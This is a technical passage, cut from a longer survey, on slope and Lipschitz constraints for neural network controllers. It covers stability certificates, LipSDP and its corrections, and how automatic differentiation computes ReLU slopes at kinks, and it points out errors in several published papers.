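because the two off-diagonal entries together produce the cross term 2cq(x − y). In their general formula for M, equation 3.6, these entries have a minus sign. In the scalar inequality, equation 3.10, the cross term has a plus sign, and so it does in the lemma's proof and in a later section of the paper. The derivation above settles the matter in favour of the plus sign. (Equation 3.6 also has its two off-diagonal blocks in each other's places, so their dimensions don't fit.)

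The paper's own example violates the version with the minus sign. With a = 0, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the first output by tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46. The correct inequality gives 0.06 + 0.23 − 0.21 = 0.08, which is positive as required. The version with the minus sign gives about −0.38.

Equation 3.6 as printed reverses the sign of c, which replaces the interval [a, b] with its mirror image [−b, −a], so anyone who implements it will test the wrong controllers. For example, if the controller π in the one-dimensional system x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + π(x_t) + e_t has slopes in [0.4, 1], each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5, and the state may grow without bound. The mirrored interval [−1, −0.4] would give factors between −0.5 and 0.1, so the test would pass. The error has no effect if all intervals are symmetric about zero, because then c = 0.

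### Proving the extension to ReLU

For ReLU networks, Jin and Lavaei propose bounding the generalised partial derivatives uniformly over the region and then using the same constraint. They say this covers functions that are continuous but not differentiable, which is too broad. The Cantor function showed that continuity is not enough. A function must be locally Lipschitz, as every ReLU network is.

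The lemma's proof uses derivatives only to show that the average slopes δ_ij exist, and the rest is algebra. There are two ways to find these slopes.

**Changing one coordinate at a time.** Start at x and replace its coordinates with those of y, one after another. After j replacements the point is

h_j = (y₁, …, y_j, x_{j+1}, …, x_n)

so h₀ = x and h_n = y. The change in output i is the sum of the changes over these n moves:

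f_i(x) − f_i(y) = Σ_j (f_i(h_{j−1}) − f_i(h_j))

During move j only the j-th coordinate varies, so f_i is a locally Lipschitz function of one variable. Lebourg's mean value theorem then gives a slope δ_ij with f_i(h_{j−1}) − f_i(h_j) = δ_ij(x_j − y_j). This slope is a generalised partial derivative at some point along the move, so it lies in [a_ij, b_ij]. If x_j = y_j, δ_ij can be any number in that interval.

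This argument uses the quantities that Jin and Lavaei name, the generalised partial derivatives, but each one-coordinate move has to stay inside the region where the bounds hold. A box, in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval, guarantees this, but convexity alone is not enough. For example, the neuron 10σ(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) is zero throughout the diagonal strip |x₁ − x₂| < 0.1, so the bounds on both slopes there are [0, 0]. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing x₁ first leads through (1, 0), where the neuron's output is 5. The two moves therefore have slopes 5 and −5, which are outside the bounds.

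The idea comes from the design of observers, algorithms that estimate a system's state from incomplete measurements. An observer's error depends on the difference between f at the true state and f at the estimated state, so its designers also need a constraint on differences. For this step, Jin and Lavaei cite Zemouche and Boutayeb's 2013 paper *On LMI conditions to design observers for Lipschitz nonlinear systems*, which reformulates the Lipschitz property to obtain less restrictive conditions. Arezki, Zemouche and colleagues restate its underlying lemma in *State observer design method for a class of non-linear systems* (2020). In their version, each δ_ij depends only on the two endpoints of one move, and f need not be differentiable. The change over the move divided by x_j − y_j can serve as δ_ij, and if f has Lipschitz constant γ, this ratio lies between −γ and γ.

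**Going straight from one input to the other.** The vector mean value theorem gives a single matrix D with

f(x) − f(y) = D(x − y)

where D is a weighted average of generalised Jacobians at points on the segment from y to x. Take δ_ij to be the entry of D in row i and column j. If the region is open and convex, the segment stays inside it. Bounds on the generalised partial derivatives over an open region are also bounds on the entries of the generalised Jacobians, so δ_ij lies in [a_ij, b_ij].

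Here the region only needs to be convex. This matters for stability proofs, which often use the region where an energy function xᵀPx stays below a given level. That region is an ellipsoid rather than a box, so changing a single coordinate can easily move a point outside it.

Jin and Lavaei place no condition on the shape of B, and without one the lemma can fail even when f is differentiable throughout B. For example, the function f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 1. If B consists of these two half-lines, the derivative is zero everywhere in B, so the lemma would imply that f(−1) = f(2), but the two values differ by 1.

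### Why the convex hull costs nothing

The second proof takes convex hulls twice, once in the definition of the generalised Jacobian at a kink and once over the points of the segment. Neither widens the bounds, because a closed interval contains the limits and weighted averages of its points. We therefore get the same intervals for a ReLU network as if we skipped its kinks.

This works because an interval is convex, so it contains all averages of its elements. The derivative g of σ is 0 or 1 wherever it exists, so it satisfies the stricter condition g(1 − g) = 0. But the average slope of σ between −1 and 2 is 2/3, which does not satisfy that condition. A constraint on differences must hold for these average slopes, and for a single ReLU the smallest interval that contains them all is [0, 1].

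The bounds must also be uniform over the region, as Jin and Lavaei require. At the origin, the example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) has the generalised partial derivatives {0} and {1}. With only these as bounds, the lemma would imply f(x) = x₂, but f(1, 2) = 3. Taking the bounds from the origin alone is an easy mistake to make with a controller, because the origin is the state at which it is supposed to operate.

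### The constraint for the example network

Over the whole plane, the slopes of the example network lie in [−1, 1] for x₁ and in [0, 2] for x₂. In stability analysis, one of the two inputs is usually the equilibrium, here the origin, where f is zero. The lemma then gives f(x) = q₁ + q₂ with

x₁² − q₁² ≥ 0 and q₂(2x₂ − q₂) ≥ 0

At x = (2, 1) the output is 2. If we change the second coordinate first on the way from the origin to x, we pass through (0, 1), where the output is 1, so q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 1. The straight line from the origin to x lies in the wedge with gradient (0, 2), which gives q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 2. Both pairs satisfy the inequalities and add up to 2. The network and the input therefore do not determine the q's uniquely, so a certificate must hold for all values that the inequalities allow.

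We can use the multipliers to derive a Lipschitz bound from these constraints. With λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 2.5,

5(x₁² + x₂²) − (q₁ + q₂)² = 5(x₁² − q₁²) + 2.5q₂(2x₂ − q₂) + 5(x₂ − q₂/2)² + (2q₁ − q₂/2)²

as expanding the right side confirms. The first two terms on the right are at least zero by the lemma, and the other two are squares. So |f(x)| ≤ √5‖x‖. The same identity, with x − y in place of x, gives the Lipschitz constant √5 ≈ 2.24 for all pairs of inputs.

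No other multipliers can improve on this, because the linear function x₁ + 2x₂ also satisfies the slope bounds and has Lipschitz constant √5. The network's true constant is 2, but the lemma does not use the fact that the slope in x₁ is zero whenever the slope in x₂ is 2.

### Does it contain the ordinary Lipschitz constraint?

Jin and Lavaei claim that it does. For a differentiable function with Lipschitz constant l, they set every interval to [−l, l], use the same multiplier λ for all slopes of the first output, and set the other multipliers to zero. They conclude that their constraint reduces to

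l²‖x − y‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ 0

With these choices, however, the weighted sum is

λ(l²‖x − y‖² − q₁₁² − … − q₁ₙ²) ≥ 0

This inequality covers only the first output. Even for a function with one output, it bounds the sum of the squared q's, whereas the Lipschitz constraint bounds the square of their sum, which can be n times as large. For example, the partial derivatives of l(x₁ + … + xₙ) all equal l, so the function meets the entry bounds, but its gradient has length l√n. If m outputs all equal this function, the Lipschitz constant is l√(mn).

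The two constraints match in a special case that includes the tanh and sine example. If each output depends on only one input and no two outputs share an input, slopes between −l and l imply a Lipschitz constant of at most l.

Arezki and colleagues make a similar claim. Their lemma, which they credit to Zemouche and Boutayeb, treats having Lipschitz constant γ as equivalent to having all slopes δ_ij between −γ and γ. The first implies the second, but the converse is false. Their observer design starts from a Lipschitz function and uses only the valid direction, so the error does not affect it.

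Jin and Lavaei's certificates also remain sound. Every function with Lipschitz constant l has slopes between −l and l, so a certificate for the entry bounds covers it. But the certificate must also cover functions with much larger Lipschitz constants, so it may fail where the ordinary constraint would succeed.

### Entry bounds and norm bounds compared

For the example network, we can work out exactly which outputs each constraint allows. The entry bounds are equivalent to

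|f(x) − x₂| ≤ |x₁| + |x₂|

and the Lipschitz constant 2 to |f(x)| ≤ 2‖x‖, in both cases for differences from the origin.

| Input | Output | Allowed by the entry bounds | Allowed by the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 to 4 | −4.47 to 4.47 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | −1 to 5 | −4.47 to 4.47 |

The entry bounds are tighter in most places because they include the sign of each slope and treat the inputs separately. They rule out a fall in the output when only x₂ increases, which the Lipschitz constant can't do. At (1, 2), however, the Lipschitz constant gives the lower upper limit because it excludes the case where both slopes are at their extremes. A proof can use both constraints, each with its own multiplier, which limits the output at (1, 2) to between −1 and 4.47.

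Another advantage of the straight-line proof is that its matrix D satisfies every convex bound that the Jacobians satisfy, including a bound on their norm. The slopes from the coordinate-by-coordinate proof satisfy only the entry bounds. For instance, the example network's output rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0 as the input moves from (0, 1) through (1, 1) to (1, 0). The average slopes on the two steps are 1 and 2, and the vector (1, 2) has length √5, which is greater than the length of any gradient of the network. The average gradient on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is (0.5, 1.5), with length about 1.58.

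The two constraints together still allow the slope vector (1, 0), which is not a weighted average of the network's four gradients. Excluding it would require a constraint on which neurons can be active at the same time.

Jin and Lavaei compare the constraints on two control problems. One has four aircraft flying in formation, each controlled from its distances to its neighbours. With the ordinary Lipschitz constraint, they could certify controllers with constants up to 0.8. Setting the slopes for observations that a controller does not receive to zero raised the limit to 1.2, and replacing symmetric intervals with mostly one-sided ones raised it to 2.5. For generators in a model of the New England power grid, the corresponding limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. (They call the step from 0.4 to 0.6 a doubling, but it is an increase of half.)

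The first step in each case is a real gain because it covers every controller with the given inputs and the stated Lipschitz constant. The last figures are not directly comparable because, with a margin of 0.1, the one-sided interval for a limit of 2.5 is [−0.25, 2.5]. This excludes a slope of −1, which the symmetric interval [−1.2, 1.2] allows. These are also the intervals for which the sign in equation 3.6 matters.

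Jin and Lavaei chose the one-sided intervals by watching the controller's gradients during training. If a slope had been positive for the latest iterations, they assumed that it would stay above a small negative limit. The lemma requires the limit to hold at every input in the region, but a ReLU controller can have a very different slope in a wedge that no training run has reached.

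## 2018 to 2025: the stability test built on the constraint, and constraints on single neurons

Limits on a controller's slopes guarantee stability if we can show that the system is stable with every controller within those limits. Jin and Lavaei do this with a semidefinite program that contains the slope limits but none of the network's weights. Most later work applies the same kind of constraint to each neuron separately, which requires the weights and often gives a tighter result.

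### The loop and its gain

Take a linear system with state x and control input u:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, u = π(x) + e

Here π is the controller and e is a disturbance. In reinforcement learning, e also includes the random exploration that the learner adds to its actions. The loop has a finite L₂ gain if some number γ satisfies

∫₀ᵀ |x|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |e|² dt

for every time T and every disturbance e of finite energy, starting from rest.

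The proof uses a storage function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. V plays the role of energy stored in the system. Suppose that at every moment

dV/dt ≤ γ|e|² − |x|²/γ

This is a dissipation inequality. V is zero at the start and never negative afterwards, so integrating both sides from 0 to T gives the gain bound.

To obtain this inequality, write the controller's output as Wq. The vector q contains the slope terms q_ij from the lemma, taken between the current state and the equilibrium at zero, and the matrix W of zeros and ones adds them up. Let φ_ij(x, q) be the left side of the lemma's inequality for one slope. Theorem 3.3 asks for a matrix P and multipliers λ_ij ≥ 0 such that

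2xᵀP(Ax + BWq + Be) + |x|²/γ − γ|e|² + Σ λ_ij φ_ij(x, q) < 0

for all x, q and e that are not all zero. The first term is dV/dt. Every φ_ij is at least zero for a controller within the slope limits, so dropping the sum leaves the dissipation inequality. The condition says that a symmetric matrix has only negative eigenvalues, and for a fixed γ this matrix is linear in P and the multipliers.

Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ and raise it until the program has a solution. Multiplying the condition by γ would avoid this search, because the condition becomes linear in γP, γλ and γ², and a single semidefinite program can then minimise γ².

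The argument uses derivatives only in the lemma, so the ReLU version of the lemma gives a ReLU version of the theorem. The argument also applies at each moment, so learning can change the controller while the system runs.

Theorem 3.4 adds a nonlinear part g(x) to the right side of the system equation. A stable linear filter takes the input and output of g and produces a signal z. The theorem requires g to satisfy an integral quadratic constraint, ∫₀ᵀ zᵀM_g z dt ≥ 0 for every T, with a known matrix M_g. The storage function then depends on the filter's state as well as x, and the sum of constraints includes zᵀM_g z. The published proof treats zᵀM_g z as non-negative at every moment, although the constraint guarantees only that its integral is non-negative. The conclusion still holds because the proof integrates this term anyway.

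### One neuron in the loop

The test is simple enough to solve by hand for

dx/dt = −ax + kσ(x) + e

with a and k positive. The slopes of kσ lie in [0, k], so φ = q(kx − q). With V = px², the condition is

−2apx² + 2pxq + 2pxe + x²/γ − γe² + λq(kx − q) < 0

The terms containing e are largest at e = px/γ, where they add up to p²x²/γ. The terms containing q have the maximum (2p + λk)²x²/(4λ). The best multiplier, λ = 2p/k, reduces this to 2pkx². Dividing by x² and multiplying by γ leaves

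p² − 2γ(a − k)p + 1 < 0

which has a positive solution p exactly when γ(a − k) > 1. The test therefore succeeds if and only if k < a, and it certifies every γ above 1/(a − k).

Neither result can be improved. While x is positive, the loop follows dx/dt = −(a − k)x + e. If k > a, every positive state grows, and if k = a, the state accumulates the disturbance without decay. If k < a, a constant positive disturbance e₀ drives the state towards e₀/(a − k), so over a long time the ratio of energies approaches 1/(a − k)², the square of the certified gain. With a = 1 and k = 0.6, the gain is 2.5.

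With the sign error in equation 3.6, the test would succeed for every k, including those for which the state grows exponentially.

### When the test is exact

Jin and Lavaei also study when the semidefinite program can fail even though the loop is stable. They replace the controller with a surrogate in which every term q_ij varies independently within its own slope limits. Any controller that meets the limits is a sum of such terms, so stability for all surrogates implies stability for all of these controllers. By Theorem 3.13, it also implies that the semidefinite program has a solution.

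The proof is geometric. Each signal q of unit energy passes through the linear system to produce x, and integrating each φ_ij over time gives a point with one coordinate per slope. If all its coordinates were non-negative, some surrogate could turn x back into q, and the loop would sustain itself without any disturbance. If the loop is stable, these points must therefore stay away from the region where all coordinates are non-negative. The closure of the set of these points is also convex, because two signals can be averaged by scaling them and delaying one for a long time, so that their energies add and their overlap vanishes. A plane must then separate this set from the non-negative region, and the plane's coefficients are the multipliers.

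The theorem is stated for a single surrogate, but it must apply to all of them. In the scalar loop, the surrogate q = 0 is stable for every k, but the program has no solution once k ≥ a. The proof also allows surrogates whose output at one time depends on the state at another, a wider class than functions of the current state.

The test can still reject a loop that is stable. Put the example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) into

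dx₁/dt = −ax₁ + f(x), dx₂/dt = −ax₂ + f(x)

In terms of v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂, this is

dv₁/dt = −av₁ + 2σ(v₁) − 2σ(v₂), dv₂/dt = −av₂

The difference v₂ decays to zero, and v₁ then follows the scalar loop with k = 2, so the loop is stable exactly when a > 2. But the network's slope limits, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], also allow the linear controller x₁ + 2x₂, which makes the state grow at rate 3 − a when x₁ = x₂. The test fails when a ≤ 3 and succeeds when a > 3.

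The surrogates do not cause the failure at a = 2.5, because x₁ + 2x₂ is itself a controller within the limits. The failure is the correct result if learning could turn the network into that controller, but the test is too strict if the network is final.

### What the theorem assumes

Both theorems require the system to be stable without control, meaning that every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. This is unavoidable if every slope interval contains zero, since the controller could then do nothing. But the proof never uses the assumption, and the program can succeed without it. For example, dx/dt = 0.5x + π(x) + e is unstable without control, but it passes the test for slopes in [−3, −1], with p = 1, λ = 0.5 and any γ above 4.

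The loop must be well posed, meaning that for each disturbance it has a solution that depends only on past and present disturbances. A fixed ReLU controller has a finite Lipschitz constant, which guarantees such a solution for the linear system above. The controller must also output zero at the equilibrium. A network with biases generally doesn't, unless its designer subtracts its output at the equilibrium.

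**Trajectories that stay where the slope limits hold.** The theorems assume limits on a region B, but nothing in them keeps the state inside B. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 3σ(x − 1) + e

The controller's slope is 0 between −1 and 1, and on this region the test certifies every gain above 1. However, a disturbance that pushes the state beyond 1.5 makes the state grow forever. Limiting the disturbance's energy prevents this. The dissipation inequality gives V(x(T)) ≤ γ∫₀ᵀ|e|² dt, so the state stays in an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ r inside B if γ times the total energy of the disturbance is less than r.

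The program has a manageable number of slopes, one q_ij for each pair of state and control input. The aircraft experiment described next has 15 states and 4 control inputs, so it has 60 slopes before we remove those that are always zero. Adding neurons to the controller doesn't enlarge the program.

### Aircraft and generators

Jin and Lavaei also trained controllers for the aircraft formation and the power grid, the two problems on which they had compared the constraints. Each generator shares its rotor angle and frequency with only some of the others, so the generators, like the aircraft, act on partial information.

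| | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with the initial controller | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost with the learned controllers | 41.0 | 23.9 |

The costs fell by about 30% and 53%, but each figure comes from one typical run. The certificate guarantees a finite gain but makes no guarantee about cost.

The linear model of the aircraft had an eigenvalue at zero, so Jin and Lavaei could apply the method only after a conventional controller had stabilised it. The nonlinear terms satisfied their constraints only for roll angles within 90 degrees and phase differences between generators within 60 degrees. Jin and Lavaei assume that the systems stay within these ranges.

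To keep a policy within the certified limit during learning, they scale down its weights whenever its Lipschitz constant exceeds that limit. On the power grid, learning without this scaling performed slightly better at first, but its performance began to fall after about 500 iterations, and it eventually lost all its gains as the Lipschitz constant kept growing. Learning with the scaling improved steadily. This supports limiting the slopes, although the scaling only limits the Lipschitz constant and doesn't enforce the one-sided intervals used to certify the highest limits (2.5 for the aircraft and 1.1 for the power grid).

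### A constraint that needs no derivative

ReLU never decreases, and its output never changes by more than its input. For any two different numbers u and v, the average slope (σ(u) − σ(v))/(u − v) therefore lies in [0, 1]. We need no derivative to see this, not even a generalised one. If a neuron's input changes by Δv and its output by Δw, then

Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0

This is the inequality from Jin and Lavaei's lemma for a single slope in [0, 1], but here we apply it to each neuron inside the network rather than to the network as a whole. The weights then give the exact relations between neurons.

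Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to build LipSDP, a semidefinite program for Lipschitz bounds in the Euclidean norm. For a network W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ with one hidden layer, the number L is a valid bound if there are multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δw‖² − 2 Σ tᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0, where Δv = W₁Δx

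for all Δx and Δw. The sum is at least zero for every real pair of inputs, so ‖W₂Δw‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. For deeper networks, the program stacks the neurons of all layers and links each layer's Δv to the previous layer's Δw.

For the example network, t₁ = t₂ = 2 and L = 2 satisfy the condition, because the left side equals 2(Δv₁ − Δw₁)² + 2(Δv₂ − Δw₂)² + (Δw₁ + Δw₂)². The bound is exact, while the slope limits on the whole network gave √5. The product of the layers' constants is also 2 here, but |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) separates the two methods. Its product is 2, while LipSDP with t₁ = t₂ = 1 gives

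Δx² − (Δw₁ + Δw₂)² = 2Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) + 2Δw₂(−Δx − Δw₂) + (Δx − Δw₁ + Δw₂)²

All three terms on the right are at least zero, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is the true value.

### The coupled multipliers and their correction

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. The pairs were supposed to exploit the fact that all neurons apply the same function. At any given input, the input-output values of two neurons are two points on the graph of σ, so the slope between them lies in [0, 1]. LipSDP, however, works with changes between two inputs, so it would need

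(Δw₁ − Δw₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − Δw₁ + Δw₂) ≥ 0

which can be false. Each neuron starts its change from a different place on the graph.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample. Let the first neuron's input rise from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, the outputs by 0 and 1, and the product above is −1.5. (Their matrix form doubles it, so the value should be −3 rather than the printed −2. It is negative either way.)

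The error leads to false certificates. The function σ(x) − σ(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so Δv₁ = Δv₂. With a multiplier on the pair, the program then accepts every positive L as a Lipschitz bound. Pauli and colleagues show the same failure on a tanh network that approximates a cosine.

They keep the version with one multiplier per neuron, which is sound. For this function it returns 1, the correct value. It also returns 1 for σ(x) − σ(x), which is always zero. The two functions differ only in a bias, and LipSDP uses only the weights. Any sound bound that ignores the biases must be at least 1 for both.

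Per-neuron multipliers add computing time that slope limits on the whole network avoid. In the 2019 experiments, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. A network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons took about 12 minutes, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for each piece. This brings back some of the looseness that comes from multiplying bounds for individual layers.

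A later method, ECLipsE, replaces the single large constraint with a chain of smaller ones, one per layer, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of matrix norms. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activations such as GroupSort, which sorts groups of neurons and so doesn't treat each neuron separately.

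### Controllers with known weights

The same constraint improves the stability test for the loop that contains the example network. Take the storage function V = v₁² + μv₂². Without a disturbance, the limits on the two neurons give

dV/dt ≤ −2(a − 2)v₁² + 4|v₁v₂| − 2aμv₂²

If a > 2, the right side is negative for every nonzero state when μ exceeds 1/(a(a − 2)). The per-neuron constraint therefore reaches the true stability limit.

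| Information about the controller | Loop certified when |
|---|---|
| Slope limits [−1, 1] and [0, 2] | a > 3 |
| Lipschitz constant 2 | a > 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Weights, with slope limits [0, 1] on each neuron | a > 2 |

The ordinary Lipschitz constraint does better than the slope limits here because it excludes the controller x₁ + 2x₂, whose gradient has length √5.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed this approach for discrete-time systems. They don't require the system to be stable without the controller, and one of their test cases is an inverted pendulum. For a linear system without disturbances, they compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

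They choose a range for the input of each first-layer neuron and propagate these ranges through the network. Each neuron then gets an interval that contains its average slopes, measured from the equilibrium, over its range. A ReLU that stays on has slope 1, and one that stays off has slope 0. A ReLU is undecided if its range includes both positive and negative inputs. For instance, if the equilibrium input is 1 and the range is −1 to 3, the average slopes lie in [0.5, 1]. If the equilibrium input is 0, the interval is [0, 1] however small the range. Shrinking the region around the origin therefore doesn't tighten the constraints for a ReLU controller without biases, but those constraints hold everywhere.

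The semidefinite program has one condition that makes V decrease at every step and another that places the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the chosen ranges hold. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore never leaves it. Yin and colleagues thus prove that the ranges hold along the whole trajectory, which Jin and Lavaei's theorems assume. Another theorem covers systems with delays and other perturbations.

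Measuring slopes from the equilibrium can also enlarge the certified region. In dx/dt = −x + 3σ(x − 1), the derivative of the controller jumps to 3 at x = 1, so limits on the derivative certify nothing beyond that point. The average slope from 0 to x is 3(x − 1)/x, which stays below 1 until x = 1.5. In continuous time, Yin and colleagues' argument certifies every initial state with |x| < 1.5. No larger symmetric interval is possible, because x = 1.5 is itself an equilibrium. Jin and Lavaei's program would also work with these average slopes, because its proof compares the state only with the equilibrium.

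The better approach depends mainly on whether the weights will change. For a finished controller, the per-neuron constraint uses more information and can certify loops that can't be certified from slope limits alone. During learning, every update changes the weights, so the per-neuron certificate has to be computed again. One solution of Jin and Lavaei's program covers all policies within the slope limits, including very large networks and those with undisclosed weights, but someone still has to prove that each policy meets the limits.

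*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses per-neuron constraints to design controllers for systems that contain neural networks, and acknowledges that these constraints make the designs conservative.

### Training within a limit

One way to meet the limits is to build them into training, but LipSDP doesn't allow this directly. Its condition is convex in L² and the multipliers when the weights are fixed, but it isn't jointly convex in all three because it contains products of the weights and multipliers.

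Pauli and colleagues fix the multipliers in advance and set the lower slope limit to zero, which is correct for ReLU. This makes the Lipschitz condition convex in the weights. They train with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps two copies of the weights. One copy fits the data and the other satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and repeated updates bring the copies closer together. The guarantee holds throughout training, but only for the copy that satisfies the condition.

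ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, avoid fixing the multipliers. Their method, Lip-Loop, first rewrites each activation so that its slopes lie in [−1, 1]. For ReLU this means σ(v) = v/2 + |v|/2, with |v| as the new activation. They then replace the multiplier matrix by its inverse and absorb it into the transformed weights, after which the Lipschitz condition is convex in all the new variables. They also use one multiplier per neuron, explicitly to avoid the counterexamples.

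Training as a whole is still not convex, because neither the loss nor the equation that links the new variables to the network is convex. The method is therefore not guaranteed to find the best network, although any network it converges to satisfies the bound. Its semidefinite step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons.

For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a second method, RS-LMI, which splits the condition by layer and projects each part onto a random low-dimensional subspace. They report competitive accuracy and better Lipschitz bounds on image datasets up to ImageNet. But their Theorem 5.1 shows that the best value for each layer is the square of its weight matrix's spectral norm, so the combined bound is just the product of the layers' spectral norms. For a network that computes |x|, this product is 2, while LipSDP gives 1. A matrix inequality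 can also hold on a subspace and fail outside it, so relying on a network trained this way requires first computing the spectral norm of each full weight matrix.

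## 2018 to 2020: when automatic differentiation returns a wrong slope at a kink

The constraints on single neurons let each ReLU have any slope between 0 and 1. Libraries for training neural networks instead assign each ReLU a single slope, even when its input is exactly zero and the slope doesn't exist. The gradient they return at such a point can lie outside Clarke's generalised gradient, and it can be wrong even if the network has an ordinary derivative there.

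### Backpropagation and the slope at zero

Automatic differentiation breaks a program into simple steps and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. Backpropagation, the form used to train neural networks, runs the network once, stores each neuron's input, and then works back from the output, multiplying by the weights and slopes of one layer at a time. With one hidden layer, the result is one of the matrices W₂DW₁ that Clarke's chain rule allows, where D holds the neurons' slopes. If a neuron's input is exactly zero, the software library sets its slope to a fixed number s. PyTorch and TensorFlow both use s = 0.

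Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), in which both neurons have input zero at x = 0. The function equals x, so its slope is 1, but the chain rule gives 2 − s − s, where s is the value used for σ′(0). This is 2 when s = 0. The function σ(x) − σ(−x) also equals x, but the chain rule gives s + s, which is 0 when s = 0. Kakade and Lee (2018) give this second example in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, where they also write x in two more complicated ways.

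| Formula, equal to x | Chain rule at 0 with slope s | Result for s = 0 | Results if each neuron may have its own slope in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) | 2 − 2s | 2 | [0, 2] |
| σ(x) − σ(−x) | 2s | 0 | [0, 2] |
| 10x − 9(σ(x) − σ(−x)) | 10 − 18s | 10 | [−8, 10] |
| σ(σ(x)) − σ(−x) | s² + s | 0 | [0, 2] |

No single value of s gives the correct slope for all four formulas. The first three are correct with s = 1/2, but the last is correct only when s² + s = 1, or s ≈ 0.62.

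Backpropagation can also fail at a genuine kink. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example σ(x) − ½σ(−x). Its generalised gradient at zero is [½, 1], but backpropagation returns 0.

Other functions with kinks have the same problem. Despres (2025) computes the maximum of four numbers in PyTorch in two ways, with a loop and with the built-in function. When all four numbers are equal, PyTorch returns the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) for the loop and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) for the built-in function. He also shows a function that is zero everywhere, for which PyTorch returns a slope of −1.5 at zero. Subtracting the built-in maximum of t, 2t, 3t and 4t from the loop maximum would produce this value, since 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

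The returned slope depends on the program as well as the function. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, describe it as an "intensional derivative", the derivative of whichever formula the program uses at the given input. For example, 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) equals x and so has slope 1, but at x = 0 both ReLUs use the formula 0, which leaves 2x, with slope 2. Intensional derivatives obey the chain rule at every input and equal the ordinary derivative at almost every input. Differentiability almost everywhere is not enough to guarantee the second property. The paper uses variants of the Cantor function to construct two continuous functions for which the chain rule fails on a set of positive measure. ReLU networks avoid this because flat boundaries separate their linear pieces.

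### Bounding every answer the chain rule can give

Jordan and Dimakis replace the single result with a set. The chain-rule set of a network at x contains every result that backpropagation could return if each neuron with input zero had its own slope in [0, 1]. For the first two formulas in the table, this set at zero is [0, 2], which contains the correct slope, 1.

The convex hull of the chain-rule set always contains the generalised Jacobian, because Clarke's chain rule is an inclusion. If every matrix in the chain-rule set has norm at most L throughout an open convex region, L is therefore a sound Lipschitz bound there, though it may be loose. A loose bound still gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x is positive, and we want a certificate at x = 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 1. If the program computes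 x by one of the first two formulas, the bound is 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. With the third formula, the certified radius is 0.1.

A single value from backpropagation at a kink doesn't provide this protection. For σ(x) − σ(−x), backpropagation returns a slope of 0 at x = 0, which would suggest that the output doesn't respond to its input, and so that no perturbation could change the label.

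Even when backpropagation returns a correct element of the generalised gradient, the norm of that element is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but at zero backpropagation returns s − s = 0, where s is the value it uses for σ′(0). The generalised gradient there is [−1, 1], which contains 0, and an upper bound has to cover the whole interval.

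### General position

Jordan and Dimakis then give a condition under which the chain-rule set is no larger than it needs to be. The condition, called general position, is that in a network with d inputs, the points where any k neurons switch together form finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k, if there are any such points. So at most d neurons can switch at the same point.

The example network f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) satisfies this condition. It has two inputs, each neuron switches on a line, and the two lines meet in a point, which has dimension 2 − 2 = 0. If the neurons have slopes s₁ and s₂ at the origin, the chain rule gives

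s₁(1, 1) − s₂(1, −1) = (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂)

As s₁ and s₂ range over [0, 1], this covers exactly the generalised gradient there, which is a square. Backpropagation returns the corner (0, 0), which is the true gradient in the wedge where both neurons are off.

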